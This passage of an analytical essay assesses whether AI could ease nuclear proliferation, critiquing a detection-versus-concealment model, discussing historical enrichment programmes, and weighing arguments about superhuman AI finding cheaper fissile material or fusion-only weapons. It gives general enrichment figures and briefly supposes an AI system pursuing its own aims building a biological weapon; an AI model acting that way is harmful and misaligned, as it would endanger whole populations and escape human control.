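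The table below shows how much the results depend on the ceiling. It uses the published equations with fast AI progress and changes only the ceiling. The results for ceilings below 120 are rough recalculations that Allison and Herzog did not publish.

| Ceiling on P | Undetected attempts, ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts, heavy investment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | Less than 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.28 | Less than 0.01 |
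| 70 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 120 (original) | 0.40 | 0.39 |

With a ceiling of 50, fast AI produces less risk than slow AI does in the original model. P still rises quickly at first, though less steeply than with a ceiling of 120, and never overtakes D. With a ceiling of 60, P overtakes D and the risk is about nine times as high. Raising the ceiling beyond 70 barely changes the basic result, because detection is already near its floor.

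The ceiling also determines whether better detection is worth paying for. Allison and Herzog's finding that heavy investment in detection barely helps against fast AI holds with a ceiling of 90 or 120, but with a ceiling of 70 the same investment cuts the risk by about nine-tenths. The figure of 1.44 also depends on the ceiling, because extra states are tempted only when P is far ahead. With a ceiling of 70, it falls to about 0.45.

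An appendix to the article tests how sensitive the results are to six of the model's settings, including the ceiling. Varying the ceiling from 100 to 140 had only a secondary effect. But every ceiling in that range is far above any value D reaches, so the test couldn't show what happens when material limits keep detectors ahead.

None of this means that 50 is a better guess than 120. P has no units, so nobody can find the right ceiling by measuring a real factory or laboratory. A low ceiling means that a secret programme would still be fairly easy to catch however good its designs were, because it would need uranium, a conversion plant and people. A high ceiling means that AI could help to hide those as well, or make them unnecessary.

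### Other assumptions behind the numbers

The model's results also depend on its starting point, which may be too optimistic. With a gap of −30, the equation gives today's detectors a better than 99.99% chance of catching a secret programme. That seems much too high, since Iraq kept one hidden for about nine years and published studies suggest that small centrifuge plants are very hard to find.

It is also higher than the standard Allison and Herzog cite. They set the steepness of the detection curve to match an IAEA target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of material, and infer that about one secret enrichment effort in ten goes unnoticed. The 90% figure is generous for secret plants, because a diversion from declared stocks is easier to detect than an undeclared plant. In their equation, however, detection is about 90% only when D is roughly 5 points ahead.

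Starting P at 45 instead of 20 would match the 90% figure. The model would then give about 0.41 undetected attempts in ten years with slow AI progress, and about 0.44 with fast progress. Allison and Herzog say their results are robust to the size of the initial gap as long as detectors start ahead. That is roughly true for fast progress, but this change more than doubles the result for slow progress. If detectors have only a narrow lead today, the speed of AI progress matters much less than whether AI helps with concealment at all.

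Allison and Herzog also use P to cover technologies that help with very different tasks, including designing a weapon, making parts and producing fissile material. An AI system that was good at weapon design could therefore raise P without making an enrichment plant any cheaper or harder to find. Measuring the material bottleneck would require a separate index.

The model also leaves out lead time. It counts an undetected attempt as soon as a government makes it, and it does not allow for failure. A real programme has to stay hidden for years, during which detection might improve or an employee might talk, and it may never work. Libya spent years on centrifuges and achieved little. Allison and Herzog sometimes describe R as the number of successful attempts, but a safer reading is the number of programmes that start undetected, of which fewer should produce a bomb.

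Allison and Herzog acknowledge many of the model's limits. They describe it as a way to structure thinking and compare policies, and say it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which strongly influence whether a state wants a bomb. They also say the calculation treats attempts as independent of one another, although real ones aren't. They consider AI only as a tool for people, and exclude AI systems that pursue their own goals. In *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, a browser version that lets users change the settings, Allison and Herzog (2025) call the model a conceptual framework, "not a forecast".

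According to the appendix, the results depend most on how strongly easier concealment tempts new states, followed by the assumed 10% minimum chance of detection. Allison and Herzog admit that they had no precedent for the temptation settings and chose values that seemed plausible. The article is inconsistent about the effect of the detection minimum. The main text says that raising it to 15% would halve the risk from fast AI progress. Under the published equation, however, that change would reduce the basic figure by only about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall from 90% to 85%. The effect is also modest in the appendix, where lowering the minimum from 25% to 5% raises the risk by about a quarter.

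### Montgomery's four stages

Montgomery reaches a very different conclusion without a mathematical model. In his 2025 essay he argues that emerging technologies, including AI, will probably have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages and looks for what might limit its effect at each one:

- **Diffusion:** new users get access to the technology. Export controls, computer security and sabotage can prevent this.
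- **Adoption:** users put it into production or widespread use. This is difficult if they lack tacit knowledge, suitable industry or the money and patience to experiment.
- **Integration:** users change their existing systems to make room for it. Complicated programmes are hard to reorganise, and badly run ones struggle to do it.
- **Stabilisation:** other governments respond, for instance with arms control, stronger norms or measures to build confidence.

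The first stage would probably be the easiest for an enrichment method designed by AI, because a design can be copied as a file. Adoption would be harder, because nobody would have experience running the equipment. A government that already had centrifuges would also face the integration problem, since, as Montgomery points out, a programme built around one way of producing fissile material may find it difficult to switch to another.

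His pages on AI itself are mostly about detection. He thinks that AI and better satellite images initially favour the people looking for secret programmes, but he notes that AI systems can be fragile and hard to interpret, which may reduce confidence in their results. Governments could use AI to create fake images and spread disinformation as cover for a secret programme. They could also study satellite images to learn which kinds of building are easy for analysts to find, and disguise their own. He says little about using AI for design, except that it could speed up prototyping of centrifuge parts.

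This gap is significant because his history of copied and purchased technology doesn't cover the questions that a new process invented by an AI system would raise. But the obstacles he describes don't depend on who produced the design. Even a brilliant design has to go through adoption and integration, and evidence from Pakistan and Libya suggests that these stages can take years.

Montgomery argues more broadly that the contest between nuclear proliferation and efforts to stop it tends to correct itself. He borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for a system in which reactions to a change often reduce its size. Governments tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's secret programme and again after discovering A. Q. Khan's network, and Montgomery expects them to do the same if AI makes proliferation much easier.

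Allison and Herzog's model has no such reaction, because D improves on the same dates whatever happens to P. In the fast scenario, P stays more than 50 points ahead for most of the decade, yet detectors make only their two ordinary upgrades, although governments that could see this happening would probably do more.

Both of the reactions that Montgomery describes, however, followed the discovery of a secret programme. At the model's 10% floor and normal attempt rate, outsiders would discover a new programme only once every 200 years on average, so governments would get very few warnings. They could react to progress in AI itself, or to exercises in which their own experts tried to hide a plant, but they would have to act before there was a scandal. Even a strong reaction might come after someone had made a bomb. Pakistan, for example, had nuclear weapons by the time the controls improved.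 Montgomery could therefore be right about net effects over decades even if one or two more states acquired nuclear weapons during the years when detection lagged behind.

### The reply that AI spreads skill

Allison and Herzog argue in response to Montgomery that his examples are mostly about hardware, which governments failed to use well because they lacked skilled people and competent institutions. They say general-purpose AI is different because it can supply some of the missing skill. It is also spreading quickly through ordinary commerce, so a government would probably already have people who know how to use it.

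They add that this could happen without any company wanting to help weapons programmes. Companies train their models to be good at science, mathematics and programming because those abilities sell, and some of the same abilities would be useful in nuclear work. A specialised tool for some part of the nuclear industry might never have enough customers, but a general model could do part of its job.

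This answers part of Montgomery's case well, since AI might have supplied some of the reasoning missing from Khan's drawings. It could do much less about a shortage of machine tools or a leader who appoints the wrong people.

Their main analogy is weaker. They compare AI users to Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of the country's military drone operations. Racing drones and military drones require many of the same skills. But using a chatbot well doesn't involve the skills needed to run an enrichment plant, and a country could have millions of daily AI users and nobody who has worked with a centrifuge.

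Bajema and Zarka found that the people who can build advanced AI systems rarely work in the same team as the people who understand nuclear engineering, and that their institutions often have different priorities. A programme that uses AI may also need new tacit knowledge, because its staff have to learn when to trust the system and how to adapt their work to it. Many experts interviewed for the study thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice.

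That last point applies mainly to beginners, and Bajema and Zarka think the need for tacit knowledge might fall much faster if AI came to match or exceed human knowledge in every field. So the dispute is partly about which kind of AI each side means. The obstacles Montgomery describes are convincing for AI that advises people who still have to do the work. Allison and Herzog's fast scenario assumes AI that can replace much of that expertise, and the scenario is not independent evidence that AI will do so.

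### The precedent of 3D printing

About ten years ago, 3D printing caused similar worries. Montgomery quotes a 2015 *Washington Post* headline predicting that people who could already print guns at home would be printing nuclear weapons next. Some specialists had the more sober worry that printers could make parts for enrichment equipment. The Stanley Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), a summary of a Berlin workshop, warned that the technology could help people evade export controls. A digital file is easy to send across a border, and a government that could print a part wouldn't have to buy it from a foreign supplier.

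3D printing turned out to be harder to use than enthusiasts had suggested. Montgomery cites a 2017 assessment for the German parliament, which said that expectations were often greatly exaggerated. Printers were slow and struggled with large parts, people still had to do much of the work before and after printing, and engineers knew less about how printed parts would behave than about conventional ones. He adds that using the printers well requires a lot of tacit knowledge, so he expects countries that already have nuclear weapons to benefit more than those seeking their first.

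Montgomery says there is no evidence that 3D printing has increased the risk of proliferation, though the study he cites is also from 2017. This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful secret programme would try not to leave such evidence. Allison and Herzog based their slow growth rate partly on the spread of 3D printing, so they treat each doubling of an enabling technology as a doubling of P. But if printers have become much more common and capable without noticeably helping anyone to hide a nuclear programme, P should rise more slowly than the technology does. The same would apply to AI if most of its improvement came in tasks that have little to do with building or hiding a plant.

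A 3D printer makes a part that somebody already knows how to design, and it can't help an inexperienced team work out why the part broke. AI might be able to design the part and diagnose the failure. Allison and Herzog, like Bajema and Zarka, think the two technologies could be used together. Even then, the printed parts would be only one piece of a plant, which would still need uranium, power and people to run it.

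## Arguments about AI that designs better than any human

Lack of skill was the main obstacle for the buyers of stolen centrifuge blueprints. An AI system far better than any person at science and engineering might not have that problem. Nobody has shown that such a system exists, but several prominent people in the field expect one soon, and some think it could find things humans have missed. It might discover a much cheaper way to make fissile material, invent a weapon that doesn't need any, or run factories that build ordinary enrichment plants too quickly for anyone to respond. These possibilities differ greatly in what physics would have to allow and in how much experimentation and construction they would need.

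### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if atomic bombs had been easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of useful nuclear energy "moonshine", and on a walk afterwards he thought of the chain reaction. In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard realises that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough to make a bomb.

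The discovery would have been almost impossible to keep secret. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The government could not have confiscated all the ingredients, because glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people with grudges would have destroyed many cities.

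In 1933, nobody could have ruled out a nuclear bomb made from easily obtained materials. Physicists learned only later that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so it was luck that the material turned out to be hard to produce. Bostrom's example shows that people can be one discovery away from a disaster without knowing it.

Bostrom's thought experiment, in which glass, metal and a battery can cause a nuclear explosion, doesn't show that physics still contains such a discovery. He treats that as an open question, and notes that those materials will not in fact cause one. Physicists have also spent about ninety years measuring how atomic nuclei behave, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a common metal that can sustain a chain reaction. They know much less about how cheaply someone could produce the materials that do work. Physics determines which materials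 a fission bomb needs, but the difficulty of making them depends partly on engineering, and the centrifuge has already reduced that difficulty once.

If there is an easy way to release so much energy, it might never have happened by accident. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that accidents cover only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange matter, while someone who understands the physics can look where success is most likely. Nielsen, a physicist, imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is almost unknown. Its inhabitants would have to learn a lot of chemistry before they suspected that their deserts could burn.

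Nielsen doesn't claim that an easy route to nuclear weapons is likely. But a very capable AI would be good at searching for one deliberately, so the fact that nobody has found one by accident is weak evidence about what the AI might find. Human scientists' failure to find one is better evidence, since they were also searching deliberately.

Experts can be wrong too. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an American military chief who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." But Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, and the physicists who understood fission disagreed with him, so his mistake is a better reason to check an expert's field than to ignore experts.

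### A cheaper way to make the material

The laws of physics allow much more efficient enrichment than centrifuges achieve. The theoretical minimum energy for producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium is less than one kilowatt-hour, about as much as a dishwasher uses in a cycle. Centrifuges use at least half a million kilowatt-hours. No real machine could get close to the minimum, which assumes a perfect process running infinitely slowly.

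Saving energy would not help a weapons programme much, however, because electricity is already a minor cost. Nielsen similarly argues that bombs are expensive for reasons other than the energy they release. He calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices.

An AI-designed process would therefore have to save on machines, skilled labour or development time. No known physical law sets a minimum for any of these or guarantees that a cheap process exists. Someone would still have to test prototypes with real uranium, and even a very small plant would need tonnes of it.

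*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online article, predicts that AI will make several kinds of weapon much cheaper, but treats nuclear weapons as an exception. It argues that free expert advice would still leave "the irreducible physical costs of enrichment and large-scale industrial manufacturing". That is a good argument about AI that helps people use known methods. But the article also speculates that superintelligent engineers might produce antimatter efficiently enough to make bombs from it. Engineers who could do that might well find a cheaper way to separate isotopes, so the costs of enrichment are irreducible only if the methods stay the same.

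Nielsen quotes a passage in which Bostrom advises researchers who care about the long-term future to avoid certain subjects, including laser isotope separation.

### A weapon that needs no fissile material

Existing hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but they need fissile material for the fission explosion that starts it. A pure fusion weapon would work without that explosion. If one were possible, whoever had the design could avoid the bottleneck of obtaining fissile material, and inspectors looking for uranium and plutonium would have nothing to find.

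The United States tried to develop a pure fusion weapon. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) includes a 1998 statement that the department had invested substantially, but that "no credible design for a pure fusion weapon resulted from the DOE investment". It adds that the country is not known to have such a weapon and is not developing one.

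This failure is more discouraging if the programme was likely to find a workable design, assuming one existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the programme would have had a 60% chance of finding it, the failure should lower that estimate to about 29%. If it would have had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

The statement gives too little detail to choose between such figures. It is stronger evidence against a simple design, which a well-funded programme would probably have found, than against a very difficult one. An AI that designs much better than any human would have its biggest advantage with difficult designs, so the American failure is weaker evidence of what that AI could do than of what another government could do.

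The centrifuge became practical only after the Manhattan Project had given up on it, so it is a partial precedent for success after failure. It is only partial because Beams's earlier work with chlorine had already shown that the principle worked, whereas nobody has publicly demonstrated a pure fusion weapon of any size.

This possibility therefore depends the most on what physics allows. An AI might find that no usable weapon can work without fission, in which case more intelligence would not help. If its calculations suggested that one could work, it would still need experiments to check them, and few laboratories can create the extreme conditions involved. The cost of manufacturing would matter only if those experiments confirmed the calculations.

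### Ordinary plants built very quickly

An AI-run industry could use centrifuges, which require no new physics, but it would need robots and factories that could do most of the mining, manufacturing and building with little human help. A large enrichment plant that now takes about three years to build might then take a few months.

Building a plant quickly would not by itself produce material quickly. A plant designed to supply one weapon a year takes about a year to make its first significant quantity, however fast robots build it. Making that amount in a week would require about fifty times the capacity, which on Habib's figures for older centrifuges means roughly 26,000 square metres of floor space and ten megawatts of power.

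Such a plant would be fairly easy to notice but much harder to stop in time. Satellites might photograph it every day while governments still disagreed about its purpose. Its large size would still help reveal it, but the plant could finish its work before anyone had a chance to act. Uranium mining, conversion and metal production would also have to speed up, since a finished enrichment hall is useless until its feed arrives.

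People would also have to build the first robots and factories with existing suppliers, which would probably take years and attract a lot of attention. A state that succeeded could use the same industry to make drones, missiles and ships. Nuclear material might then be one of the less important things it could produce quickly, especially if it already had nuclear weapons.

### How far intelligence has to wait for the physical world

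In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects AI to speed up science enormously but lists five things that would still limit it: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. A secret weapons programme might ignore the laws that slow down a company, but it would still have to wait for equipment to arrive and experiments to finish.

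Suppose a new process takes ten years to develop, with six years spent on thinking and design and four on building and running equipment. If AI did the thinking and design ten times as fast, the total would fall to 4.6 years, and even at a thousand times as fast it would still be about four.

Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits in time by inventing faster kinds of experiment, building better instruments and finding other workarounds. Some of his critics think he is still too cautious. They argue that nobody can be confident a bottleneck will remain once AI has given it more thought than all of humanity ever has.

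This is a reasonable objection to treating the four years as fixed. They might consist of eight six-month rounds of building and testing. If better design cut the rounds to four, and automated workshops halved the length of each, the physical work would take one year. So the time saved depends heavily on how many prototypes the AI needs, and nobody has measured that for a hard industrial process.

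Simulation could reduce the number of physical tests needed, and it may work better for enrichment than for biology, because scientists understand the basic physics of gases, light and spinning machines well, while living cells have many interactions that nobody has mapped. But wear, corrosion and contamination are harder to predict from basic physics, and they can determine whether a plant runs for a day or a year.

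Bostrom describes two episodes that show calculations can't always be trusted without a test. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would release four to eight megatons. It released 15, because part of the fuel they had left out of the calculation also contributed to the explosion. Better software would make fewer such mistakes, but an AI might still need an experiment to find out whether it had made one.

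Automated laboratories could shorten each round, though the published examples still handle only small tasks. Amodei points out that an AI could also direct human technicians.

Amodei estimates that the most important biological discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He notes that the same few people often make these discoveries, that many came from small projects, and that some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

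The history of enrichment fits this pattern only in part. The practical centrifuge also came decades after the idea, but much of the delay came from unreliable machines rather than a missing insight. If Amodei's tenfold estimate did apply, the roughly 20 years in which engineering helped to delay SILEX might have shrunk to two. But he bases his estimate partly on researchers being able to pursue many biological discoveries at once, while engineers developing one machine usually have to learn from each prototype before they build the next.

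These limits are therefore a better reason to expect that a new enrichment process would be delayed than that it would never work. A delay of several years would give other governments a chance to notice, but it might not deter a patient government that was confident the process would work.

### Whether cheaper material would bring dominance

A government that found a shortcut would still be far from having power over rivals with large arsenals. Snyder's modelled laser plant produces enough material for about one weapon a year. Supplying a hundred weapons a year would take a hundred times the capacity, or about 30,000 square metres at the same output per square metre.

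A better separator would need less floor area but not less uranium. Even the imaginary separator that is ten times as compact and efficient as Habib's centrifuges would need about 5,000 square metres, two megawatts and at least 300 tonnes of natural uranium a year. A country with a big nuclear industry might already have that much uranium, but any other country would have great difficulty hiding mining or imports on that scale.

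The United States has 361 tonnes of HEU for weapons, or roughly 13,000 significant quantities. A plant producing a hundred significant quantities a year would take more than a century to match that. China has an estimated 14 tonnes, or about 500 significant quantities, so the same plant could double China's stock in about five years. But China could also do this with ordinary centrifuges.

More nuclear material would not necessarily let a state dominate its rivals. Bostrom writes that the world had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986, yet neither superpower could safely attack the other. Both had submarines and other weapons that could survive a first strike and retaliate. A state would have to prevent that retaliation to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and cheaper uranium enrichment would do little to help.

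### The case for decisive new weapons

People who expect AI to produce decisive weapons are mostly thinking of inventions other than new ways to make fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence. Its examples of subnuclear dominance include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A strategic monopoly might come from finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or from missile defences that could stop any retaliation. The paper's examples do not include a cheaper way to make fissile material.

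Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any one of these weapons. They describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", so a sceptic would have to explain why every route will fail, including routes that nobody has thought of. If there were five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 41%. They also cite Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which shows how quickly confident dismissals can go out of date.

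The advantages of a long lead in AI could also add up, even if none was decisive alone. A state with such a lead might find enemy submarines more easily, intercept more missiles and confuse its rivals about what was happening. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and countries without it to "a war between humans and mice". In those circumstances even a small nuclear arsenal might be enough to coerce others, and a state without one might find a quick source of fissile material very useful.

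One main weakness in this case is that the routes are not really independent. They all need AI of roughly the same ability, and most of them need large amounts of new equipment. Tracking submarines across an ocean takes many sensors, and stopping a full-scale missile attack takes many interceptors, all of which factories would have to make. Construction and testing could therefore delay several routes at once.

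Rivals would also have time to react. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect governments to sabotage an AI project that threatened to give one state a monopoly. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not. The leader would have to stay ahead long enough to turn designs into working weapons, and protect its computers throughout that time. These obstacles make a monopoly harder to achieve, but the attempt would still be dangerous because fear of a monopoly could start a war.

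Even so, the case for decisive AI weapons is stronger than the case for dominance through cheaper fissile material, because it addresses the problem of retaliation and includes many ways to succeed.

### What a few weapons could change

Even a few weapons could matter a great deal to a group that had none. Bostrom considers "moderately easy nukes", a scenario in which five semi-skilled people could make one bulky, low-yield bomb a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive, but that well-resourced terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. His examples are al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

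If bombs were even easier to make, the total damage could be enormous without anyone building a large plant. Bostrom points out that one person would still find it very difficult to make and deliver hundreds of bombs. But hundreds of people might each destroy a city, because any large population includes a few people who would want to. The difficulty of scaling up would hinder a state seeking dominance but give much less protection against many small attackers.

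A cheaper separator alone would not create the world of Bostrom's thought experiment, because each group would still have to find several tonnes of uranium, process it and build a weapon. Something close to that world would require almost every step to become easy, or a weapon that needed no fissile material. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy's description of the raw materials for nuclear weapons as "effectively unavailable", and says that biology worries him by far the most. A small group with very capable AI would probably find a biological weapon easier to make than a nuclear one, and so might an AI system pursuing its own aims.

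A state without nuclear weapons is in a better position than a small group because it can import uranium, employ engineers and control access to its buildings. It also doesn't need to match anyone's arsenal. If it mainly wanted to deter an invasion, a plant that made enough material for one weapon a year could supply a useful deterrent within a decade.
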